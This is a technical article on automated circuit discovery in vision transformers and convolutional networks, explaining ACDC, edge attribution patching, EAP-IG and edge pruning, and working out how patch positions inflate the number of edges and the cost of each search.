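# Automated circuit discovery in vision transformers and convolutional networks

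## What a circuit is and how algorithms search for one

Automated circuit discovery is a group of methods for finding which parts of a trained neural network produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks through their internal computations. A researcher represents the network as a graph of components and their connections, and an algorithm searches the graph for a circuit, a small part that can reproduce the behaviour on its own. The behaviour has to be narrow, such as scoring "zebra" above "horse" on photographs of zebras, because a circuit for something as broad as classifying images would probably include most of the network.

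The idea of a circuit began with image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced by hand the weights between neurons of InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, and showed how the network builds a car detector from wheel and window detectors. Most of the algorithms that later automated the search came from research on language models, but they don't depend on text. They need only a graph, pairs of inputs, and a number that measures the behaviour.

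### The network as a graph

The nodes of a computational graph are the network's components. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output reaches the second's input. Information flows in one direction, from the image to the output scores, so the graph has no loops. A circuit is a subgraph that connects input to output and that researchers propose is sufficient for a given behaviour.

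The nodes and edges of a circuit depend on the architecture. A vision transformer cuts the image into equal squares, called patches, and turns each into a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and whose final value usually feeds the classifier. The positions that hold the patch vectors are called patch positions. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between positions so that the representation of one patch can depend on the contents of another, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

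Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite their input. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which every later component takes its input. If $z_u$ is the output of node $u$, and $f_v$ is the computation inside node $v$, then

$$z_v = f_v\Big(\sum_{u \text{ upstream of } v} z_u\Big),$$

where the embedded image counts as the first node. This is why transformer graphs are so dense. A head in layer 2 contributes a term of its own to the input of an MLP block in layer 11, so the two share an edge even though nine layers separate them. The sum also makes surgery on single edges possible, because one can exchange one term and leave the others alone.

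In a convolutional network the natural nodes are channels. A channel is a two-dimensional map that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. To compute channel $v$, the network slides a small grid of weights, a kernel, over each channel $u$ of the previous layer and adds up the results:

$$z_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(c_v + \sum_{u} K_{uv} * z_u\Big).$$

Here $*$ is the sliding operation, $c_v$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each pair of channels has one kernel $K_{uv}$, which serves as the edge. As in a transformer, the input to a node is a sum with one term per edge, and most of the methods built for transformers also apply here. Unlike a transformer edge, which only passes on a node's output, a kernel has its own weights, so a researcher can remove a convolutional edge by deleting those weights as well as by changing the activation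 that travels along it.

The graph depends partly on what researchers choose to count as a node. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list several options for transformers: whole heads and MLP blocks, heads split into their query, key and value parts, individual neurons, and separate nodes for each token position. A finer graph can separate two jobs that one head does at different token positions, but it also has many more edges. A figure such as "2% of the edges" therefore means little without the total number of edges and a definition of what counts as one.

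### Clean runs, corrupted runs and patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it. They start with a clean input, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted input, which is similar but has the relevant evidence removed or changed. A typical pair in language-model research is "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", where the correct next verb changes from "are" to "is". For an image model, the pair might be a photograph of a zebra and the same photograph with the stripes painted out.

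Activation patching runs the network on the clean input but replaces one activation with the value it had in the corrupted run. The change in the output is the effect of that activation. For an edge with clean activation $e$ and corrupted activation $e'$, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the size of the effect as

$$\big|\,L(x \mid \mathrm{do}(E = e')) - L(x)\,\big|,$$

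where $x$ is the clean input, $L$ is some measure of the output and "do" marks a forced value. Some researchers patch in the opposite direction, putting clean values into a corrupted run. That asks whether a component can restore the behaviour, rather than whether its loss damages it, and the two answers can differ.

Researchers mostly use one of two measures for $L$. The logit difference is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, for example zebra minus horse. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution of the altered network with that of the intact one. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, and it counts a shift either toward or away from the correct answer as damage.

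Some studies set a component's activation to zero, and others replace it with the average activation over a dataset. The usual objection to zeros is that a later layer may never have received a zero in that place during training. The network can then break because the input is unfamiliar, even if the component was unimportant. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, accept this objection but think averages are a reasonable alternative in practice. Patching from a corrupted input at least supplies a value that the network itself produces.

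However, every result depends on the corruption used. Painting out a zebra's stripes tests for whatever distinguishes the two versions of the picture. Components that detect an animal on grass behave the same way in both runs, so patching them changes nothing and the search leaves them out of the circuit, even if the zebra score depends heavily on them. Replacing the whole photograph with one of a kitchen would put them back in the circuit. This is also a practical concern. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that different corruptions for the same task can give systematically different circuits.

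### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used three criteria to evaluate a circuit found by hand in the language model GPT-2 small. Most later work has kept the names of these criteria.

Faithfulness is how well the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the full model. The standard test runs the network on the clean input and corrupts every edge outside the circuit. Let $i_{uv}$ be 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Hanna and colleagues give node $v$ the input

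$$\sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big],$$

where $z'_u$ is the output of $u$ in the corrupted run. One detail is easy to miss. The $z_u$ in this formula is the output of $u$ in the current, partly corrupted run, and so it may differ from its value on an undisturbed clean input. Damage upstream travels through the circuit, as it should if the test is to be honest.

The result needs a scale. If the full model scores $b$ on the clean input and $b'$ on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores $b_C$, then the normalised faithfulness is

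$$\frac{b_C - b'}{b - b'}.$$

Suppose the zebra-minus-horse logit difference is 6 on the clean photograph and −2 on the corrupted one. A circuit that reaches 4 has faithfulness $(4+2)/(6+2) = 0.75$. The score can exceed 1 because networks contain components that lower the logit difference, and a circuit that omits them may do the task better than the full model does. Such a circuit doesn't describe the model accurately, which is one reason Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence, under which any departure from the model's output counts against the circuit.

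Completeness measures how much of the behaviour disappears when one removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the network. If the rest still produces the behaviour, the circuit is missing something. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call much the same test necessity and add a control. Since losing any large part of a network does some harm, they also remove a random set of components with the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test of completeness. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains that this test knocks out random parts of the circuit, both in the full model and in the circuit alone, and checks that the two still behave alike. Hanna and colleagues think this test takes a lot of computation and point out that nobody knows which random knockouts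 are sensible.

A toy example shows how a circuit can be faithful but incomplete. Two components with outputs $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, feed a unit that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$. The unit is an OR gate, since it outputs 1 if either input is 1. Both inputs are 1 on a clean image and 0 on the corrupted image. A circuit with only the edge from $x$ is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete because it omits the edge from $y$. If the edge from $x$ is removed from the full model, the output is still 1 because $y$ is 1. An image classifier that can recognise a zebra from its stripes or its mane might well contain such gates.

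Minimality, the remaining criterion, requires every part of the circuit to be necessary. Researchers test this by removing parts one at a time, or in small groups, and checking whether the behaviour suffers. Automated methods produce too many edges to test extensively this way, so in practice researchers report the fraction of edges kept, or its complement, the sparsity. Both measure the circuit's size, and a small circuit can still contain unnecessary edges.

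### ACDC: one test per edge

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, is the search algorithm that most closely follows what a researcher would do by hand with a patching tool. Conmy and colleagues specify it as follows, where $G$ is the full graph and $H$ is the subgraph that remains at each step.

1. Sort the nodes from output back to input, and let $H$ start as the whole of $G$.
2. Take the next node $v$ and pick one edge that enters it. Replace that edge's activation with its corrupted value, while every edge removed earlier stays corrupted. Call the resulting subgraph $H_{\text{new}}$.
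3. Compute how much further the output has moved from that of the full model, averaged over the dataset: $D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H)$.
4. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the other edges that enter $v$, then go on to the next node.

Because ACDC works backwards from the output, it doesn't keep edges that have no path to the output. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output. The increase in step 3 is then exactly zero for each of the node's incoming edges, so ACDC deletes them.

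The threshold $\tau$ controls the circuit's size only indirectly, since one has to run the search to see how many edges survive. It also doesn't put a useful limit on the total divergence. Each deletion raises the divergence by less than $\tau$, so $N$ deletions raise it by less than $N\tau$. With $\tau = 0.01$ and ten thousand deleted edges, that bound is 100, which is too loose to rule out anything of interest. One therefore has to measure the faithfulness of the finished circuit separately.

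The method's main weakness is the amount of computation it requires. It runs a separate forward pass over the dataset for each edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. The larger experiments on GPT-2 small, whose graph has about 32,000 edges, took several hours.

ACDC is also greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders a deletion. Its result can therefore depend on the order in which it visits the edges entering a node, and Conmy and colleagues report one task where the order did change their results. The OR gate shows why. If ACDC tests the edge from $x$ first, the output doesn't change because $y$ alone is enough to produce it, so ACDC deletes that edge. Removing the edge from $y$ would then make the output collapse, so ACDC keeps it. In the reverse order, it keeps only the edge from $x$. The original experiments with a toy transformer recovered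 only one of the two inputs, and the algorithm also tended to miss components that work against the correct answer unless the threshold was very small.

### EAP: a gradient in place of a test

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of separate tests with an estimate. The idea is the ordinary first-order Taylor approximation: to guess how much a function changes when its input moves, multiply the movement by the slope. Syed and colleagues apply it to the activation of an edge:

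$$L(x \mid \mathrm{do}(E = e')) \approx L(x) + (e' - e)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

The reason this is cheap lies in the sums of the computational graph. Moving the activation on the edge from $u$ to $v$ by some amount moves the total input of $v$ by the same amount. So the gradient with respect to the input of $v$ serves for every edge that enters $v$, and the score of an edge is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(x).$$

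One forward pass on the corrupted input gives all the $z'_u$. One forward and one backward pass on the clean input give all the $z_u$ and all the gradients. Each edge then requires only one dot product. In a convolutional network, patching an edge changes the kernel's contribution, so $K_{uv} * (z'_u - z_u)$ replaces $z'_u - z_u$, the gradient is taken just before the ReLU, and the dot product is taken over all positions in the feature map.

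To turn the scores into a circuit, Syed and colleagues average them over the dataset, sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top $k$. This can leave disconnected fragments, such as a node with high-scoring incoming edges but no outgoing ones. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit backward from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Once they have enough edges, they remove any node with no incoming edges. They also rank edges by absolute score, because an edge that suppresses the correct answer is still part of how the model works.

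The faster method is less accurate because the slope at one point can poorly predict the effect of a large change. Take a single activation $z$ that reaches the output through $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$, with clean value $z = 3$ and corrupted value $z = 0$. The clean output is 2 and the corrupted output is 0, so the true effect of patching has size 2. The function has slope 0 below $z = 1$ and slope 1 above it. Multiplying the slope by the change of 3 in $z$ therefore gives an estimate of 3 at the clean point and 0 at the corrupted point.

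Both estimates fail because each uses the slope at only one end of the path, and the slope changes along the way. Averaging the slope along the path fixes this. The slopes at $z = 0.5$, $1.5$ and $2.5$ are 0, 1 and 1, which average to 2/3. Multiplying by the path's length, 3, gives the correct answer, 2.

| Points where one takes the slope | Average slope | Estimated size of effect |
|---|---|---|
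| Clean end only, $z = 3$ (as in EAP) | 1 | 3 |
| Corrupted end only, $z = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Both ends | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| $z = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5$ | 2/3 | 2 |
| $z = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3$ | 4/5 | 2.4 |
| True effect | | 2 |

Three points give the exact answer partly by luck, because the bend falls on the border between two of the three intervals. Five points that include the clean end give 2.4, which is still closer to the exact answer than the estimate from either end alone.

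Overestimates like the 3 above distort the ranking, but a score of zero is worse because it hides the edge altogether. If the clean value were 0 and the corrupted value 3, EAP would take its slope from the flat part and score the edge at 0, although patching it changes the output by 2. With KL divergence as the metric, every edge scores zero. The divergence measures how far the output has moved from the network's output on the clean input, so before any patching it is at its minimum and every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

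### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is Hanna and colleagues' remedy. They borrow it from integrated gradients, an older method for scoring the parts of an input. EAP-IG blends the corrupted and the clean input in $m$ steps, takes the gradient at each blend, and averages:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

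With $m = 1$, the only point is the clean input, and the formula reduces to EAP. The last row of points in the table is what the formula gives for $m = 5$, the value Hanna and colleagues chose after finding that more steps made little difference. This takes about five times as long as EAP, but still far less time than testing each edge separately. Blended inputs also make KL divergence usable again, because the network's output on a blend differs from its output on the clean input, so the gradient no longer vanishes.

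Words are discrete, so in language models the blending has to happen among the vectors that represent them. Pixels are already numbers, so one can blend two images directly. But an even blend of a zebra image and a horse image is probably unlike anything in the training data, and the gradient there may reflect how the network handles odd inputs. The path is likely to stay closer to normal images if the corruption changes only a small region.

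The ReLU example makes EAP-IG look better than it is in one respect. It blended the activation itself, and an average along that path approaches the true effect as the number of points grows. EAP-IG blends the network's input instead. An activation deep inside the network need not move in a straight line as the input does, and all the other activations move as well, so the guarantee does not carry over to inner edges. Hanna and colleagues indeed found that EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, although it treated the few most important edges better. One can also blend the activations themselves, layer by layer, but the amount of computation then grows with the depth of the network.

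Moving everything at once does have an advantage, as the OR gate shows. With both inputs at 1, the gate's slope is zero, so EAP scores both edges at zero and misses them. Patching each edge separately also gives zero. EAP-IG lowers both inputs together, and once their sum falls below 1, each edge has a slope of 1. With five steps, both edges get a score of magnitude 0.4. This is wrong as an estimate of single-edge patching, where the true value is zero, but it is better for completeness because both edges can enter the circuit.

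Recent work has looked harder at where the errors come from. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in language models to nonlinearity in the network downstream of the patched component, rather than to the component itself. They propose a correction that uses the second derivative:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. This assumes a smooth network, which is fair for most vision transformers. It is a bad fit for many convolutional ones. If the only nonlinearities are ReLUs and max-pooling, the logits are piecewise linear, their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the correction adds nothing; in the ReLU example it would leave the estimate at 3.

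The choice of estimate can greatly affect which components are selected. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with a related method that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. On the same tasks in the same language models, the components selected by the two methods had an average Jaccard similarity (overlap divided by union) of only 0.23. Attribution scores are best used to propose a circuit, which can then be checked by patching.

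### Edge pruning: learning which edges to keep

ACDC judges edges one after another, and the attribution methods give each edge a score without asking which other edges will survive. Edge pruning optimises the whole selection together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, start from the problem that all these algorithms are trying to solve: among subgraphs $C$ of the full graph $G$, find

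$$\arg\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, x')}\big[ D_{KL}\big(p_G(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_C(\cdot \mid x, x')\big) \big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \geq c.$$

The goal is to make the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's while removing at least a share $c$ of the edges. Each edge can be kept or removed, so a graph with $n$ edges has $2^n$ subgraphs, too many to test them all.

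The way round this is to let edges be partly in. Each edge gets a mask $\mu_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, and node $v$ receives

$$\sum_{u} \big[\, \mu_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - \mu_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big].$$

This is the earlier faithfulness test with each edge's yes-or-no choice replaced by a mask that ranges from 0 to 1. At 1 the edge carries its current value, at 0 the corrupted value, and in between a mixture of the two. The output varies smoothly with the masks, so gradient descent can adjust them while the network's weights stay frozen.

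Left to itself, such a procedure would settle on masks like 0.4, which say nothing about membership. Bhaskar and colleagues draw each mask at random from a distribution, known as the hard concrete, that favours the two ends. For each edge they learn one parameter, $\log\alpha$. At every training step they draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and set

$$\mu = \min\Big(1,\; \max\Big(0,\; 1.2\,\sigma\big(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{r}{1-r} + \log\alpha\big) - 0.1\Big)\Big),$$

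where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression stretches that range slightly past both ends and then cuts off the excess, so that masks of exactly 0 and exactly 1 have real probability. With $\log\alpha = 0$ a mask comes out as exactly 0 in about 3% of draws. With $\log\alpha = -3$ it does so in about 71%.

The loss has two parts. One is the KL divergence between circuit and model. The other pushes the current sparsity $s$, the share of edges removed, towards a target $t$:

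$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2.$$

Training adjusts the masks to lower the total loss while adjusting $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise this term, so the penalty keeps growing as long as the sparsity is below the target. In the GPT-2 experiments, the target rose steadily from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, which gave the masks time to adjust before the penalty became severe. Runs usually settle slightly below $t$, so Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set it above 1, a sparsity that no circuit can reach. They also found that edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity, so they added a mask for each node that multiplies the masks on all its outgoing edges. Training can then shut off a useless head by changing a single mask.

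When the search ends, each mask value has to be rounded to either keep or remove its edge. Bhaskar and colleagues set the share of edges to keep equal to the average mask value, then search for the cut-off that keeps that share. If the average is 0.03, the 3% of edges with the largest masks form the circuit. Rounding changes the network, even if only slightly, so the circuit should be evaluated after rounding, and on examples that weren't used in the search. With one free parameter per edge, the masks can overfit a small dataset. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore split their data into training, validation and test sets, whereas earlier studies had evaluated circuits on the examples used to find them.

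Joint optimisation does not solve the problem of redundancy. At the OR gate, one input is enough for a perfect output, so the sparsity term favours dropping the other. Conmy and colleagues saw this with an older method that learns masks on nodes, which kept one of the two inputs along with some irrelevant nodes. In such a case, the input that edge pruning keeps would depend on the random draws.

On a language task with 200 examples, the method took about 46 minutes, compared with 21 seconds for EAP and more than five hours for ACDC. It needs more memory because each node receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, whereas an ordinary transformer keeps only their running total in the residual stream. The program therefore has to store every output separately, and in a vision transformer each output contains one vector for every patch position.

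## How patch positions multiply the cost of the search

The time a circuit search takes depends largely on the number of edges in the graph. Researchers can draw the same vision transformer as a graph with about two thousand edges or one with more than twenty million. ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, has the same shape as GPT-2 small, with 12 layers that each contain 12 attention heads and one MLP block. If one ignores positions, the two models have the same graph.

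Vision transformers often process more tokens than GPT-2 does in circuit studies, where many of the sentences have fewer than 20. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 squares, each 16 pixels wide, which gives 197 tokens with the class token. ViT-B/32 uses squares 32 pixels wide and has 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 tokens.

### Counting the edges

Suppose first that an edge stands for a connection at all positions at once. The attention heads in layer $\ell$ can receive the embedded image and the outputs of 13 components (12 heads and an MLP block) in each earlier layer, which makes $1 + 13(\ell - 1)$ senders. The MLP block comes after the heads of its own layer, so it has 12 more, or $13\ell$. Over the 12 layers this gives

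$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \big(1 + 13(\ell-1)\big) = 12 + 13 \cdot 66 = 870, \qquad \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} 13\ell = 13 \cdot 78 = 1{,}014.$$

The output receives the embedded image, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, which adds 157 edges.

Each head has three inputs. The query and the key together determine how much one position draws on another, and the value is the information that moves. In the finer of the two usual graphs, every query, key and value has its own incoming edges, so the 870 counts 3 × 12 = 36 times:

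$$36 \cdot 870 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 32{,}491.$$

Conmy and colleagues round this figure to 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small. If all the heads in a layer share one input, the total is 870 + 1,014 + 157 = 2,041. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives the same number for GPT-2 small when whole heads are the nodes. Adding up the edges by type confirms both totals.

| Sender and receiver | Separate query, key and value inputs | One shared input per layer |
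|---|---|---|
| Image to attention | 432 | 12 |
| Head to attention | 28,512 | 792 |
| MLP block to attention | 2,376 | 66 |
| Image to MLP block | 12 | 12 |
| Head to MLP block | 936 | 936 |
| MLP block to MLP block | 66 | 66 |
| Image to output | 1 | 1 |
| Head to output | 144 | 144 |
| MLP block to output | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 32,491 | 2,041 |

Edges into attention make up 96% of the finer graph, so merging them saves the most. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) does this in Vi-CD, a version of ACDC for vision transformers. Vi-CD adds an attention-input node to each layer, which receives all the edges into that layer's attention and passes the sum to every head. Each head keeps its own outgoing edges. Żukowska and colleagues estimate the saving at roughly a factor of 12, the number of heads. The calculations above give a factor of 15.9 compared with separate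 query, key and value inputs, and 5.7 compared with one input per head (11,611 edges).

The intact network computes the same thing with or without this node, because all heads in a layer take their input from the same residual stream, but the node changes which circuits the search can find. In the coarse graph, an early head's output reaches either all the heads in a later layer or none of them. The graph can't show that only one of those heads uses the output, and only in its query.

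The number of edges that a percentage represents also depends on the graph, so 10% is 204 edges in the coarse graph and 3,249 in the fine one. *Circuit Condensation*, which trains language models further so that their circuits become smaller, reports that the median share of edges kept is 7.5% for GPT-2 small and 0.37% for Qwen3-4B. The circuits are similar in size, so most of the difference comes from Qwen3-4B having 22 times as many possible edges.

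### Giving every position its own nodes

A circuit in either graph says which components matter but not where in the image they matter. To include location, one can give each component a separate node at every token position. Edges between components at the same position then multiply by the number of tokens:

$$32{,}491 \times 197 = 6{,}400{,}727, \qquad 32{,}491 \times 50 = 1{,}624{,}550.$$

These products are slightly too high for a classifier that takes only the final class token as input, because at patch positions the last layer's queries, MLP block and output edges cannot affect the classifier's output. Excluding them removes about 400,000 edges from the larger graph and leaves 6.0 million.

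Neither product includes the links that carry information between positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) add these for language models. For each head and each pair of positions, they count one link each for the query, key and value, which makes 3 × 144 = 432 links per pair. In GPT-2 a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a 12-token sentence has 78 pairs and 33,696 links, which bring the total to 423,588 edges. (Their table prints this total as "423,59.0", apparently a misprint.) In a vision transformer every position can attend to every other, so $T$ tokens have $T^2$ pairs. That adds 1,080,000 links for ViT-B/32 and 16,765,488 for ViT-B/16.

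The number of links grows with the square of the number of tokens, and links outnumber all the other edges at 76 tokens. Doubling the width and height of the image multiplies the number of patches by four and the number of links by about sixteen.

### What this does to each search

Sequential patching suffers most, because it runs at least one test per edge. The ACDC run that Bhaskar and colleagues timed on GPT-2 small took 18,783 seconds with 200 examples, or 0.58 seconds per edge. At the same rate, the graphs above would take as long as this:

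| Graph of a 12-layer, 12-head transformer | Edges | Time at 0.58 s per edge |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs, all positions together | 2,041 | 20 minutes |
| Separate inputs, all positions together | 32,491 | 5.2 hours |
| Shared inputs, 197 positions | 402,077 | 2.7 days |
| Separate inputs, 50 positions | 1,624,550 | 11 days |
| Separate inputs, 197 positions | 6,400,727 | 43 days |
| The same with attention links | 23,166,215 | 155 days |

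These figures are rough, and the real times could well be longer because a pass over 197 tokens takes more computation than a pass over a short sentence. Running time also grows with the number of examples. When Bhaskar and colleagues doubled the dataset to 400 sentences, ACDC took slightly more than twice as long.

With gradient scoring, splitting edges by position doesn't change the number of passes through the network. EAP already scores each edge with a dot product over the whole activation, which is a sum with one term per token. Keeping these terms separate gives position-specific scores, and 6.4 million of them fit in about 26 megabytes.

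EAP's formula holds only when sender and receiver are at the same position, so links between positions need a different calculation. Haklay and colleagues calculate how a head's output at position $t$ would change if one key, value or query had its corrupted value, and multiply that change by the gradient at that output. This requires a small calculation inside the head for each link but no further passes through the network.

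Memory is a bigger problem. For ViT-B/16, EAP needs the 768-number output of each of the 157 sending nodes at every position. That takes 95 megabytes per image at 32-bit precision, or 12 gigabytes for a batch of 128 images. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes EAP's memory use on language models as extremely high. Using smaller batches and averaging their scores afterwards reduces the memory needed.

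The scores are also harder to trust when there are millions of them. Each score reflects a single position, so it keeps errors that would partly cancel in a sum across positions. Among 6.4 million scores, many will be large by chance. More images would reduce this noise, but EAP's running time grows with the dataset, reaching 3.4 hours for 100,000 sentences in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests.

However, adding up scores across positions causes its own errors. If an edge raises the zebra score at the zebra's patches and lowers it by the same amount at the background patches, its sum is zero. Haklay and colleagues tested for this in GPT-2 small by comparing a ranking of edges that allows such cancellation with one that adds absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied the same ranking to different samples of the data. They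 found a similar difference when they replaced the sum of absolute values with the largest value at any position. This suggests that sums also favour edges with a little influence everywhere over edges with a lot of influence in one place. Their sentences had about 16 tokens, so both effects could be larger in an image with 197.

For edge pruning, splitting ViT-B/16's graph by position means learning 6.4 million masks. That number of parameters is manageable. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the method on the language model CodeLlama-13B, whose graph has 3,872,820 edges. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 graphics processors, but mostly because of the model's size, and ViT-B is far smaller.

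Overfitting may be the harder problem. Żukowska and colleagues use 128 images for each class circuit. With 6.4 million masks, there would be 50,000 free parameters per image, compared with about 160 per sentence in the GPT-2 experiments. The stored activations also take more memory, even if all positions share their masks. Bhaskar and colleagues padded their GPT-2 sentences to 64 tokens, and ViT-B/16 has three times as many.

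### Why a patch position has no fixed role

A position-specific circuit for a class of photographs would be hard to define even with unlimited computing power. By contrast, Haklay and colleagues' simplest text task uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where a valid continuation is a number above 41. Every sentence has the same 12 slots, and the eighth always holds the last two digits of the starting year. An edge at that slot means the same thing in all 500 examples, so averaging its score across them is reasonable.

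Patch 40 has no fixed role across photographs, since it might show a zebra's flank in one and sky in the next. Suppose an edge has an effect of 10 wherever there are stripes and 0 elsewhere, and that any given patch shows stripes in a fifth of the images. The edge's average score is 2 at every patch. An edge with an effect of 3 everywhere would rank above it, even though the first edge has a much larger effect on striped patches. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, so a circuit built from averages would probably keep the central patches and fail on a zebra near the border.

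*InversionView* (2024) describes the same dilemma for a language task in which a model counts how often a character occurs in a string. The relevant characters can be anywhere, so one option is to define a single circuit in which every position feeds the same node, but this doesn't show how the model selects the right positions. The other is to define a circuit for each input, which requires a separate search each time and produces many circuits to reconcile.

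The class token is an exception because it has the same role in every image, so position-specific edges there have a stable meaning. The same would be roughly true of patches in aligned images, such as passport photographs.

### Ways to keep the search small

The simplest solution is to patch all positions together, as Żukowska and colleagues do. An edge then carries the sender's output at every token, and removing it replaces those vectors with the ones from the corrupted image. Combined with the attention-input node, this gives the graph of 2,041 edges, small enough to test edge by edge. Patching all positions together also suits the way they corrupt images. In a sentence one can swap a single name, but an object covers many patches, so they have to remove the whole object and fill in the background.

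Studies of vision-language models often treat image tokens in a similar way. These models turn an image into a series of tokens, which a language model processes along with a written question. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to all the image tokens at once to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time to see how much of the correct answer returns. This identifies components that carry visual information but doesn't show which part of the image the information came from. Noise is also a cruder corruption than removing an object, because it destroys even the parts of the image that the question isn't about.

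A compromise is to divide the positions into groups. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses three: the image tokens, the question's tokens and the last token, where the answer appears. These were enough to show that information takes different routes for different tasks. For questions about how objects relate to each other, it passed from the image tokens to the question's tokens and then to the last token, but for recognising an object it bypassed the question's tokens.

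In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) use a version of EAP-IG to score individual attention heads and MLP neurons at each position in three vision-language models, on five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. They then group the selected components by whether they are at the image or text data, the question or the last token. When they compare the two versions, they ignore position within the data because no image patch corresponds to a particular word.

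Nikankin and colleagues' smallest circuits with at least 80% faithfulness contained 15% of the components on average for images and 7% for text. They attribute the difference to the larger number of image tokens, which require more position-specific components. But more tokens also increase the total number of components, so for the percentage to rise, the circuit must also include a larger share of the components at image positions than at text positions.

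Haklay and colleagues use the most systematic form of grouping, a schema that divides each example into labelled spans of varying length, such as "subject" or "starting year". They score every edge at the token level, add up the scores within each span or pair of spans, average over the examples and build the circuit from the results. To test the circuit, they translate it back into the tokens of each sentence. In GPT-2 small and the larger Llama-3-8B, these circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. A language model could write and apply the schemas about as well as people did when given information about which tokens mattered most to the model under study.

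A schema for images might divide the patches into the object, its outline and the background, with the class token as a fourth group. By the counting rule above, the graph would have 32,491 × 4 + 432 × 16 = 136,876 edges. Haklay and colleagues need the spans in the same order in every sentence, because information in their models flows only forwards, and they had to split one dataset in two because two names changed places. Images would not need a fixed order, because patches can exchange information in both directions, so the zebra may stand to the left or right of the tree. But someone has to segment every image, some patches will contain both object and background, and scores within a group can still cancel.

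Researchers can also avoid matching positions between images by studying one image at a time. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces paths from image patches to single words in a caption, and finds that nouns and adjectives that refer to something visible depend on a few regions. A position-specific graph suits this task, but it explains only one output. To claim that the model recognises zebras in general by the same route, researchers would have to compare many such graphs and decide when two of them are the same.

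Another way to save work is to score nodes instead of edges. With a separate node at each position, the 157 senders in ViT-B/16 become 30,929 nodes, slightly fewer than the edges of the fine graph without positions. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning* takes this approach in GPT-2 small, with 55,465 mask parameters and less memory than the edge-based methods in its comparison. However, the result lists components without showing which ones communicate.

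A search for edges can start with a method that takes little compute and discards most of them, then apply a more exact method to the rest. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running EAP before edge pruning, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-2 small. The hybrid scores all edges with EAP, removes those below a deliberately low threshold, and uses edge pruning to learn masks over the remaining edges. The test used sentences like "When Dylan and Ryan went to the store, Dylan gave a popsicle to", which the model should complete with "Ryan".

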